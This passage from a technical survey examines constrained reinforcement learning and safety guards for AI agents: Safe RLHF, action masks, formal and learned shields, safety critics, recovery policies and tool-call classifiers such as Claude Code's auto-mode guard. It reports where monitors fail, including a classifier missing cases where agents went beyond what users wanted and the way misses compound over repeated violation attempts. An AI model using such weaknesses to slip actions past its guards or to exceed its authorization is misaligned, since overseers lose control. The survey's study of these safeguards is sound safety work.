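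Han then corrected the scores fed to the penalty and multiplier, using a map fitted to another language model's labels. The correction changed the level of the scores but not their order. The trained model gave harmful help on 8.9% of held-out adversarial prompts without a budget, 7.6% with uncorrected budgets, and 4.8% with corrected ones. The refusal rate on 100 harmless test queries rose from 1.3% without a budget to 4.0% with corrected budgets, although Han reports at most 2% on a larger set of 400.

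The scorer's bias on harmful answers changed as the model learned, so Han fitted the map to answers from a whole training run. A norm model for an agent would probably need to be corrected in the same way, since it makes new errors when the agent behaves in new ways. Correcting the level of the scores also can't fix a wrong ranking. If the key scores 0.40 and some permitted action scores 0.45, no order-preserving map can rank the key as worse than that action.

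### Learned costs for language models

The best-known constrained method with a learned cost is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023). Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. The cost model learned from comparisons between responses and from labels of "safe" or "harmful", so a positive cost means a response is harmful and a negative cost means it is harmless.

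The original goal in Safe RLHF was to keep the cost of every response at or below zero. This was too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so the method limits the average cost instead and adds an adjustable safety margin. Because the costs have no fixed range, very safe responses can offset a harmful one. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average zero.

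After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the model as more helpful. Crowdworkers labelled the responses, so these figures measure harm more directly than the cost model's scores could. The cost model misclassified about 15% of test responses in the later rounds. The budget does not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also added new attack prompts and human judgements between rounds.

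A better test is their comparison of the changing multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still did worse than the changing multiplier when GPT-4 was the judge.

Later work tries to strengthen the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a safety test on held-out data and releases a model only if it passes with high confidence. If that test relies on the learned cost model, it accounts for sampling error but not for the cost model's own errors. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses harm during training. It asks people directly whether responses are harmless and uses a cautious estimate of the remaining safety margin, so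 that every policy it runs while learning is safe with high probability.

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to a prompt and rewards each by comparison with the others. GRPO can cancel out the effect of a multiplier, because it divides the differences between the answers' rewards by their standard deviation. In Han's set-up, the reward for an answer to a harmful prompt was 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the harm score and λ is the multiplier. A larger λ increases the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor, so it has no effect on the result. With this version, Han's multiplier rose above 3, yet the harm rate was 10.2%, higher than without a budget. Girgis, de Schaetzen and Rowe (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, had found a related distortion: changing one multiplier also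 changes the balance between the reward and the other constraints. The remedy is to standardize reward and cost separately before applying λ.

Safe RLHF covers only single responses, while an agent's costs build up over many actions. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the separate-standardization method to robots that act on images and instructions. A world model simulates the robot's runs, the system estimates a reward and a cost for each, and the multiplier rises when the average cost is over budget. The robot can thus learn from simulated accidents, but only those the world model predicts.

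*LCO* (2026), which deals with language-model agents that carry out everyday computer tasks, uses "constrained optimization" more loosely. Before acting, the model turns general principles into rules for the task, such as a list of files it must not delete. It then generates possible actions and repeatedly recombines and modifies them, guided by a score for both safety and usefulness. Because this search happens when the agent is choosing an action, it is closer to reranking than to training under a budget.

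## Action masks and norm-aware generation of candidate actions

A budget lets the agent break a norm occasionally, as long as violations stay low on average. An action mask is stricter and rules out every action that scores above the threshold τ. Norm-aware generation applies the norm model earlier, while the agent's list of candidate actions is being generated.

### How a mask changes the probabilities

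Suppose an agent samples its actions from a softmax, and z(s, a) is the number it exponentiates, such as a logit or a Q-value. Let m(s, a) be 1 if the norm score is at most τ and 0 if it is higher. The probability of action a is then

π(a | s) = m(s, a) exp z(s, a) / Σ m(s, b) exp z(s, b)

where the sum runs over all actions b. The numerator removes the disapproved actions, and the smaller denominator scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 again.

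In the clinic at τ = 0.5, the mask removes the window, which had a probability of about 70%. The other two actions keep their ratio of 5.5 to 1, so the key rises from 26% to 85% and the call from less than 5% to 15%. The chance of a violation falls only from 95% to 85%, because most of the window's probability goes to the key, which is also a violation.

### What the agent learns behind a mask

Many agents learn by policy gradient. After a run, the training algorithm works out how a small change in each logit would affect the reward, then moves the logits in the direction that increases the reward. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows how a mask changes this update. In its example, the agent has four actions with equal logits, takes the first, and receives a reward of 1.

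| | First (taken) | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without a mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with the third action masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with the third action masked | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

A masked action's logit receives no gradient. Huang and Ontañón also prove that the resulting gradient is correct for the masked policy. The mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable, so the usual policy gradient theory still applies. The proof holds even if the mask is wrong. If a norm model wrongly blocks an action, the agent still learns correctly, but for a problem without that action.

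Because the gradient is zero, the agent also never learns to avoid the masked action. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) notes the odd result that training lowers the probability of a permitted action that turns out badly, but not of a forbidden one. If an engineer later removes the mask, or a new phrasing brings the window's score below τ, nothing in the agent's training discourages it from breaking the window.

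One way around this is to sample with the mask but calculate the gradient without it, so that the third action in the example gets −0.25. Huang and Ontañón tried this in a simple strategy game. The policy changed much more between updates than with ordinary masking, which can make training unstable on harder tasks.

Agents vary in how much they depend on their masks. In the same strategy game, agents trained with a mask scored 40 with it and, depending on the size of the map, between 17 and 34 without it. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) took away the true mask from their largest agent in Craftax, a game with 43 actions, and its average return fell from 45.6 to −0.9.

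Zabounidis and colleagues then trained the agent's network to predict which actions were valid, and used those predictions as a mask with a cutoff of 0.5. The return was 43.2, compared with 48.8 when the same agent had the true mask. The predictions were about 99% accurate, so even a small share of errors can reduce the return. The training gave more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour most. Without that weighting, the return with predicted masks was only 21.2. The researchers advise prioritising accuracy on actions that are rarely valid but essential, such as going down a staircase.

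These masks remove impossible or disastrous actions, which an agent has no reason to take. A norm model often removes the action with the highest reward, so an agent can gain more from losing its norm mask than from losing one of the others.

### When every action is disapproved

Unlike a mask, a large deduction can fail if the rewards are larger. If a delivery were worth 100 instead of 10, subtracting 10 would leave the window worth 90, the same as the key, and the agent would choose each about equally often.

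The two methods also differ when the norm model disapproves of everything. The formula for the mask then divides zero by zero, and the outcome depends on a detail of the program. Huang and Ontañón replace each masked logit with a large negative number, −100,000,000. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses minus infinity. In the clinic, the three versions behave like this:

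| Treatment of a disapproved action | Only the window disapproved | All three disapproved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract 10 | Key 85%, call 15%, window 0.01% | Window 70%, key 26%, call 5% |
| Replace with −100,000,000 | Key 85%, call 15% | One third each |
| Replace with minus infinity | Key 85%, call 15% | Undefined |

The deductions cancel out, as before, but the large negative number makes the agent choose at random, which is undesirable in a safety mechanism. An engineer who uses a mask should therefore decide in advance what happens if the mask rules out every action.

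The simplest choice is to stop, which requires a "do nothing" action that the mask can never remove. Stopping also has to be safe. In the clinic, stopping breaks no norm, but the patient gets no medicine.

The agent can also take the least bad action, either by picking the one with the lowest norm score or by raising τ until an action passes. If the owner can't be reached and τ is 0.3, the agent would take the key (0.40) rather than break the window (0.95). That is better than the deduction, which would usually make it break the window. But the agent commits a violation that the norm model flagged, and the method works only if the norm model ranks the disapproved actions correctly.

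The agent can also ask a person. Claude Code, a programming agent, has a mode in which a classifier reviews risky commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and asks the user after 3 blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends.

Asking a person for permission works only if they pay attention. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its subscription plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These are the company's own figures, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, but the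 results suggest that a mask should leave people few enough decisions that they can consider each one carefully.

### A false alarm on the permitted route

A mask can also leave the agent with only the wrong actions. Suppose the owner gives the agent a door code, and the third of the route's four steps is letting itself in. This is permitted, but the norm model scores "I let myself in with the code" at 0.60 because it sounds like burglary. No threshold can both allow this step, which requires τ to be at least 0.60, and block the neighbour's key, which requires τ to be below 0.40.

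| Threshold τ | Routes that can still deliver the medicine |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.40 | None |
| 0.40 to just below 0.60 | Key |
| 0.60 to just below 0.95 | Key and owner |
| 0.95 or higher | All three |

At τ = 0.5, the only route left is a violation that the norm model misses. An agent that learns with this mask finds that calling the owner no longer leads to a reward, so the value of the call drops from 7.29 to 0. The agent then takes the key more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 85% without the false alarm. The false alarm affects the choice between the key and the call even though it occurs two steps later.

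A reward penalty can't make the owner's route the best one either. With discounting, that route now loses about 0.54λ, while the key loses only 0.40λ, so the key is better at any λ. But the penalty leaves the owner's route available, and at λ = 6, an agent that samples from a softmax would still call the owner and deliver the medicine about 7% of the time.

### False alarms on long routes

False alarms add up under a mask just as they do when a plan is judged by its worst step. If the errors are independent, a permitted route of n steps stays open with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the false-alarm rate per step:

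| False alarms per step | 4 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 96% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 81% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 66% | 12% | 0.003% |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, a permissible 20-step route stays open 36% of the time. If the norm model also misses 40% of violations, a shortcut with a single wrongful step stays open slightly more often. To keep the 20-step route open 90% of the time, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.5%.

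This seems to conflict with Jiminy Cricket, where Hendrycks and colleagues accepted a 10% false-alarm rate. Episodes lasted up to 100 actions, but hard policy shaping barely reduced the agent's progress. One reason is that a deduction never closes a route completely. Another is that a player can often get the same result in several ways. If every step of the 20-step route had two interchangeable versions with independent 5% false-alarm rates, the route would survive 95% of the time. (CALM also completes so little of each game that it may rarely need a long chain of specific actions.)

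False alarms therefore matter most at bottlenecks, where only one action works, such as the door code or the staircase in Craftax. Trying again doesn't help there if the norm model always receives the same sentence, because it will return the same score.

### GALAD: proposing fewer harmful actions

Ammanabrolu and colleagues call their agent GALAD (Game-value Alignment through Action Distillation). The 11-billion-parameter Delphi evaluates the example commands. A 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 learns from those evaluations and proposes commands during play.

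The examples come from transcripts of people playing more than 500 text games and from runs by programs that can play 31 games perfectly. None of these games is in Jiminy Cricket. Each example pairs a context c, made up of recent game text, with the command a that followed. Ordinary training minimizes

L(c, a) = −log P(a | c)

where P(a | c) is the probability that the small model gives to the command. GALAD multiplies this loss by Delphi's confidence that the command isn't bad:

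L_GALAD(c, a) = w × (1 − P(bad | c, a)) × L(c, a)

If Delphi is certain that a command is bad, the example has no effect. The constant w is 10 for every example, so it doesn't change how much one example counts relative to another. The method has no adjustable penalty weight λ and no threshold.

The weighting makes harmful commands rarer without removing them. Suppose the training data contained all three clinic actions equally often in the same context, and P(bad) equalled the norm score. The weights would be 0.05 for the window, 0.60 for the key and 0.95 for the call. A small model that fitted the weighted examples perfectly would propose the three actions with probabilities of 3%, 38% and 59%.

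However, GALAD generates 40 candidates at each step. In 40 independent draws, a command with a probability of 3% would appear at least once about 72% of the time. The agent would then favour it, because its Q-values contain no penalty. The actual sampling method excludes the least likely continuations, so it might drop the window, but a moderately disapproved action like the key would almost always be on the list. A false alarm, though, does much less damage than under a mask, because the door code, with a weight of 0.40, would also appear nearly every time.

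#### Results and ablations

Ammanabrolu and colleagues ran each agent five times from each of the 125 starting points. The harm score in the table counts harmful acts towards anyone, including the agent itself, regardless of severity.

| Agent | Harm score | Percent Completion | Harm per point of completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CALM, no norm model | 2.35 | 3.48 | 0.68 |
| CALM with RoBERTa policy shaping | 1.48 | 3.39 | 0.44 |
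| The same, with GALAD's training examples | 2.16 | 3.62 | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 | 0.33 |
| GALAD plus policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| GALAD plus reward penalty | 1.53 | 2.45 | 0.63 |
| GALAD plus policy shaping by the oracle | 0.45 | 3.52 | 0.13 |
| GALAD with the weighting reversed | 2.20 | 3.49 | 0.63 |

The abstract reports 4% better task performance and 25% fewer harmful behaviours. The 4% is the rise in completion from 3.62 to 3.76, or 0.14 percentage points. The 25% is the fall in harm per point of completion, from 0.44 to 0.33, compared with a different competitor. The harm score itself fell by only 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26.

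Almost all of that fall comes from three games, *Suspended*, *Deadline* and *Zork I*. GALAD's harm score was lower than that of CALM with policy shaping in 12 games, higher in 12 and equal in one. The comparison with the third agent is more favourable to GALAD, since both learned from the same examples and GALAD did 42% less harm. But the third agent used RoBERTa without context, while GALAD used the much larger Delphi with context, so the difference may come from the norm model rather than from where the agent applies it.

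The ablations, which changed one part of the agent at a time, don't settle the same question either. None of them trained the small model on the same examples without Delphi's weights, which would show directly what the weighting achieves. Reversing the weighting, so that the model preferred commands Delphi disapproved of, raised the harm score to 2.20. This is well above GALAD's score, so the weights do have an effect. But it is still below CALM's 2.35, even though CALM wasn't trained to prefer harmful commands.

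Adding policy shaping or a reward penalty to GALAD increased harm and reduced completion. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that these methods create a difficult conflict between two goals, and that it is easier to teach the agent beforehand what not to do. The strength of the penalty may also explain the result. Its weight was 10, while Hendrycks and colleagues had used a fixed penalty of 0.5. Both additions also relied on the smaller version of Delphi. When policy shaping used the oracle instead, it cut harm by 64%, so GALAD's candidates must still have included many harmful commands.

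### Restricting what language-model agents do

An agent built on a large language model can write almost any command or tool call, so an engineer can't list all its possible actions in advance and mask the disapproved ones. Rejecting disapproved proposals and sampling again has the same effect as a mask. For example, if τ is 0.5 and the clinic agent makes each attempt independently, it will choose the key 85% of the time under either method. With resampling, it would also propose the window three times in a row in about 34% of cases, enough to reach Claude Code's limit and interrupt the user.

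Several recent systems reduce such repetition by giving the agent feedback. *ToolSafe* (2026) trains a guard model to check each tool call, and the agent then reconsiders, whereas an earlier system ended the task. *OSGuard* (2026) prompts a general model to label each computer action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If an action is blocked, the agent receives a short explanation and proposes a new action from the same state. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) uses hand-written rules for its checks. If the agent runs out of attempts, a person receives an alert and the full history.

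*LEANGUARD* (2026), which also uses formal rules instead of a learned model, compared a bare refusal with telling the agent which rule it had broken. Naming the rule reduced repeated blocked calls and raised task success for four of five models. The system can also search for a similar call that the rules allow, which is another way to deal with an empty action set.

False alarms do less harm when the agent can try again. Anthropic's classifier has two stages, a quick check that errs towards blocking and a slower one that reconsiders what the first flags. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. If every false alarm ended the task, a harmless task of 20 calls would be completed 17% of the time with the first stage alone and 92% with both. Anthropic reports that a false alarm usually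 leads to just one retry.

The second stage also lets more violations through. On 52 real cases where the agent went beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. *StepGuard* describes the opposite error, in which a guard model reacts to a sensitive tool or suspicious context and overlooks that the action was authorized. About a quarter of its false alarms involved suspicious content that the agent had handled safely.

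## Safety shields built from learned classifiers

A mask judges one action at a time, so an agent can follow a series of approved actions into a situation where every option breaks a norm. The first shields for reinforcement learning avoided this by looking ahead, and their designers could prove that the agent would never break a rule. The proof requires exact rules and a model of the environment, and a norm model provides neither. Later researchers replaced the exact rules and the environment model with learned versions, which work in more settings but weaken or remove the guarantee.

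### The original shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. It must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and it must leave the valve in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre flows out.

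The designer writes these rules in temporal logic, which adds terms for time to ordinary logic. In the rule G(level < 100), G means "always". Another of the rules is

G((closed ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

where X means "at the next step". If the valve goes from closed to open, it has to stay open for two more steps. Building the shield then takes four steps:

1. A program turns the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whether the agent has broken a rule and what it still has to do, such as keeping the valve open for another second.
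2. The designer supplies an abstraction, a rough model that covers everything the environment might do. For the tank, the ranges for inflow and outflow are enough.
3. The program treats the two as a game in which the environment may always make the worst possible move. It discards every state where the agent has broken a rule, then every state where no action is sure to lead to one of the remaining states, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. What remains is called the winning region.
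4. In each state, the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the agent in the winning region whatever the environment does.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second. This shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 96 litres, opening it would be harmless for the first second, because the level could reach 98 litres at most. But the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and by then the level might reach 102 litres. A shield that checked only the next state would let the agent open the valve, and the agent could then have to choose between flooding the tank and closing the valve too early.

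Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield never breaks a rule, during training or afterwards, however badly it learns. They also prove that the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation and always leaves at least one action available. Both proofs assume that the abstraction covers everything the real environment does, so they would not hold if the inflow were 3 litres per second. The shield also needs to know the true situation. In one test, on the submarine video game *Seaquest*, the agent learned from the screen, but the shield read depth, oxygen and rescued divers directly from the game simulator.

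### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, which makes the shield an action mask with lookahead. Alternatively, the shield can check the agent's chosen action and replace it only if it is unsafe. The second placement also works on an agent that no longer learns, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

If the agent is still learning, the engineer has to decide what it learns from a replaced action. Suppose the clinic agent tries to break the window and the shield makes it call the owner instead. The engineer can record a punishment for trying to break the window, so the agent learns to avoid that action without ever carrying it out. Or the engineer can credit "break the window" with the reward that followed the call, so the agent learns that breaking the window is worth 7.29. This does no harm as long as the shield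 stays on. Alshiekh and colleagues advise keeping it on in both cases, because even the punishments don't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In one of two small grid worlds, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no punishments found the best path. The shielded agents also did at least as well as the unshielded ones in the other tests, and often learned faster.

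### Norms in formal logic

The tank's rules are purely technical, but *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, uses a similar filter for norms, based on defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means that a rule holds unless a stronger one overrides it.

The test is a "vegan" version of *Pac-Man* in which the player must not eat ghosts. The agent's only actions are north, south, east, west and stop, so the norm base needs further rules for which moves count as eating. Moving north counts if a ghost is scared (and therefore edible) and could be in the cell to the north after the move. At each step, a theorem prover works out which moves the norms forbid, and the trained agent picks the best of the others. An engineer can change a norm without retraining the agent, and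 can see why the supervisor blocked a move.

If every move breaks a norm, the supervisor picks the move with the highest score, which is the number of norms the move complies with minus the number it violates. The score ignores how serious each norm is, so a move that involves one murder can score higher than a move that breaks two promises.

Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 games with each set-up. These four used an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts:

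| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| No eating of ghosts | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No eating of blue ghosts | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| No eating of blue ghosts, no entering danger spots | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The 0.01 comes from a single ghost, but it shows the supervisor's main weakness. Pac-Man can get stuck in a corner with a scared blue ghost next to him. He can also eat a power pellet and a ghost in the same move, and the norm doesn't apply in time because the ghost only becomes scared when he eats the pellet. Using reports of past violations, the researchers found four places in the maze where this could happen and added a norm by hand against entering them when a ghost is near, whereas the tank's shield calculates such restrictions.

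The supervisor can also influence the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent, so that the agent can learn to avoid such places.

### How an approved action leads to a dead end

The same thing can happen at the clinic. Suppose the agent has promised to deliver the medicine today and has time for one trip, either to the clinic or to a pharmacy that is certain to be open. One time in ten, the clinic's owner doesn't answer the phone, and the agent must then break the window, take the neighbour's key or break its promise. A norm model that receives "I walk to the clinic" would accept it, because walking there violates no norm. By the time the model rejects an action, the agent has no acceptable options left.

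A formal shield would block the walk because the owner *might* not answer. Even if the owner missed only one call in a million, the shield would still block the walk, since the game allows the environment any move that the abstraction permits. A shield can use probabilities instead, as in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), but someone has to supply those probabilities.

For most social norms, nobody can write down the rules, let alone everything that other people might do. Each part of the formal shield has a learned counterpart, with its own way of failing:

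| Formal part | Learned replacement | New source of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules in temporal logic | Norm model | Misses and false alarms |
| Abstraction of the environment | World model | Events that it doesn't predict |
| Winning region | Safety critic | Wrong risk estimates in unfamiliar situations |
| Replacement action from the winning region | Recovery policy | An attempt to get back to safety that fails |

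### Safety critics

A safety critic estimates how likely the agent is to commit a violation later if it takes a given action now. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one in much the same way as a Q-value. If state s is already a violation, its risk is 1. Otherwise

risk(s, a) = γ × the expected value of risk(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the agent will take there. The agent may then choose only actions whose risk is below a set limit. If it finds none, it takes the one with the lowest risk.

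In the example, walking to the clinic has a risk of 0.10 if γ = 1 and every option there is correctly labelled. A limit of 0.2 allows the walk, while a limit of 0.05 rules it out, so the agent goes to the pharmacy. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the same limits on a simulated agent that moves with random errors and can reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits. The agent took the bridge at 0.2 and the long way round at 0.05. With a lower γ, the critic gives less weight to distant violations, just as discounting weakens distant penalties.

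A critic needs examples of violations to learn from, so the researchers first train it where failures do little damage, for instance in a simulator. They use runs in which the critic's own limit was already in force. If the data included runs from reckless early versions of the agent, walking to the clinic would look dangerous simply because those versions went on to break the window.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the agent's risk stays below the limit while it learns a new task, under four assumptions:

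- The critic's estimates are exactly right for every situation in its training data.
- An action that can lead straight to an unsafe state does so with a probability above the limit.
- The training data covers every situation that comes up in the new task.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

The last assumption largely excludes the dead end at the clinic. The first is unrealistic even for robots, and the researchers say their experiments don't rely on the four assumptions. In one experiment, a four-legged robot with the critic had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second. It fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4, about a third as often as a robot without the critic. When a robot hand had to turn a cube, the critic led to the fewest drops, but the agent without it performed better at the task.

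In these tests a program could easily tell whether the robot had fallen. If a norm model labels violations instead, the critic also learns the norm model's mistakes. Suppose the agent takes the key whenever the owner doesn't answer, and the norm model doesn't flag this as a violation at τ = 0.5. The critic then learns that walking to the clinic has no risk. A single missed violation at the end of a route can therefore make every earlier step look safe.

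### Recovery policies

A shield that blocks an action has to replace it with another. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) train a task policy only to maximize reward and a recovery policy only to reduce the risk estimated by a safety critic. When the critic's estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds the limit, the recovery policy takes over.

The researchers record the result of a recovery action as if the task policy's proposal had caused it, as in the option above where breaking the window is worth 7.29. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded. It kept proposing unsafe actions because its experience didn't connect them with what happened next.

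The critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded violations. To collect these for the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent in various spots and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm has to lift out a block without toppling the others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results. Examples of norm violations, such as theft, may be harder to collect because few people would let an agent commit them.

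*Recovery RL* also compares entry points more fairly than the Jiminy Cricket comparison did. Most of the competing methods used the same critic with the same initial training, and the researchers tuned λ for those that needed it. These methods put the risk into the agent's objective, through a penalty or a Lagrange multiplier. In six simulated tasks, the separate recovery policy achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a physical robot it achieved three times as many, although with only three runs per method. This ratio exaggerates small differences when violations are rare, but in the block-lifting task the best version of the recovery method also had the most successes and the fewest violations.

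In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. So the critic had usually detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy hadn't learned how to avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because a system could call a person at that point instead. At the clinic, a person called after the owner had failed to answer would face the same three bad options.

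The critics in both projects treat a violation as a single bad state, but rules like the one about the valve concern a sequence of states. *RECREG* (2026) develops recovery-based shielding for such rules.

### Simulating the next few steps

Another way to look ahead is to simulate. An earlier method for Atari games used the real game as its simulator and, in the worst case, had to try every sequence of actions. With 18 possible actions, five steps give almost 1.9 million sequences. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a learned world model and samples possible futures rather than trying them all.

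Before each action, their shield simulates 512 futures in which the agent takes the action and then follows its usual policy. Each simulation covers 15 steps, and a safety critic estimates the risk from there to step 30. The aim is to keep the chance of a violation in those 30 steps at or below 10%. To allow for sampling error, the shield allows the action only if at least 99% of the futures (507 of the 512) are free of violations. Otherwise a backup policy, which the agent must also learn, chooses the action.

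They prove how many samples such an estimate needs. To get within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, a shield with a learned world model needs a number of samples N with

N ≥ (2 / ε²) ln(2 / δ)

Goodall and Belardinelli set ε to 0.09. With 512 samples, the formula then guarantees only about 75% confidence, and 95% would take about 910 samples. The guarantee also requires a very accurate world model. At every step and in every state, the predicted probability of any event may be off by at most ε divided by the number of steps, here 0.09 / 30 = 0.003. They call this assumption quite strong and suggest that it may only need to hold in situations that matter for safety. It certainly fails early in training, because the world model, the critic and the backup policy all start untrained.

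The practical results were good but uneven. Each agent played for 10 million steps:

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Violations with Lagrangian penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 |

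The reduction ranges from 21% in *Enduro* to 97% in *Kung-Fu Master*. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may account for some of it. The shielded agents scored about as well as the unshielded ones or better, probably because avoiding a hit or a crash helps a player win. Obeying a norm, by contrast, often reduces reward.

In *Seaquest*, the formal shield prevented every violation of its two rules, while the learned shield let through more than 40,000 violations of a somewhat longer list, even though the labels in these games were always correct. With a norm model supplying the labels, the 512 simulations would estimate how often the model will flag a violation rather than how often a violation will occur. If the model never flags taking the key, running more simulations will only make the shield's wrong estimate more precise.

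### Written rules with learned facts

A designer can also keep the rules and learn only the facts they apply to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) does this with ProbLog, a programming language in which a fact can have a probability. A neural network might estimate that there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8. Written rules define what counts as a crash and state that an action is safe if it causes none. The program then calculates P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s, and the shield changes the policy π to

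π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, b) π(b | s)

where the sum runs over all actions b. For the clinic, take P(safe) to be 1 minus the norm score:

| First step | Original probability | P(safe) | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break the window | 70% | 0.05 | 15% |
| Take a neighbour's key without asking | 26% | 0.60 | 66% |
| Call the owner | 5% | 0.95 | 19% |

If the estimates were accurate on average, the chance that the agent's action is acceptable would rise from 23% to 58%. The shield needs no threshold, but it rules out an action only if P(safe) is exactly zero. If the owner couldn't be reached and only the window and the key remained, the agent would still break the window 18% of the time.

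The method makes errors easier to trace, because a rule such as "taking something without permission is theft" stays fixed, and only the estimate of whether the neighbour gave permission can be wrong. The whole calculation is also differentiable, so the agent can learn with the shield in place. Looking several steps ahead is harder because, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), the designer has to write the future transitions into the program, which may be cumbersome to do exactly.

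### Guards for language-model agents

*ShieldAgent* (2025) applies a similar division to agents that use websites and other tools. Its explicit rules refer to predicates, statements that can be true or false of an action, such as "the user has agreed to this payment". A language model plans how to check each predicate, carries out the plan with tools and assigns a truth value. The system then uses these values to work out whether the action complies with the rules.

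Checks like these delay every action. To save time, *ShieldAgent* keeps a record of the recent interaction and a long-term memory of checks that have worked, and it uses similar past checks as examples for new ones. If the system mistakenly stores a wrong check as a success, it could repeat the error in later checks.

The accompanying benchmark, ShieldAgent-Bench, records each violation along with the policies that apply, so researchers can test whether a guard's reason is right as well as its verdict. But explicit rules don't restore the original guarantee, because a language model still judges whether the user has agreed, and the classifier in Claude Code went wrong most often on that question.

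### How misses add up

A guard's recall is the share of violations it catches. If an agent attempts 10 violations and the guard's errors are independent, even a guard with 90% recall has only a 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, probability of catching all 10.

| Recall | All of 10 attempts caught | All of 50 caught | All of 100 caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
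| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Guards in current use are not near the bottom row. Anthropic's two-stage classifier has a miss rate of 17%, so it would catch all of 10 attempts about 16% of the time. Misses add up only over attempted violations, whereas false alarms add up over every harmless step, so a guard is much more likely to catch every violation if the agent rarely attempts any.

Assuming that the guard's errors are independent is optimistic, although correlated errors don't always lower these figures. If an agent tried the same thing 10 times and the guard gave the same verdict each time, the guard would have a 90% chance of catching all 10 attempts and a 10% chance of catching none.

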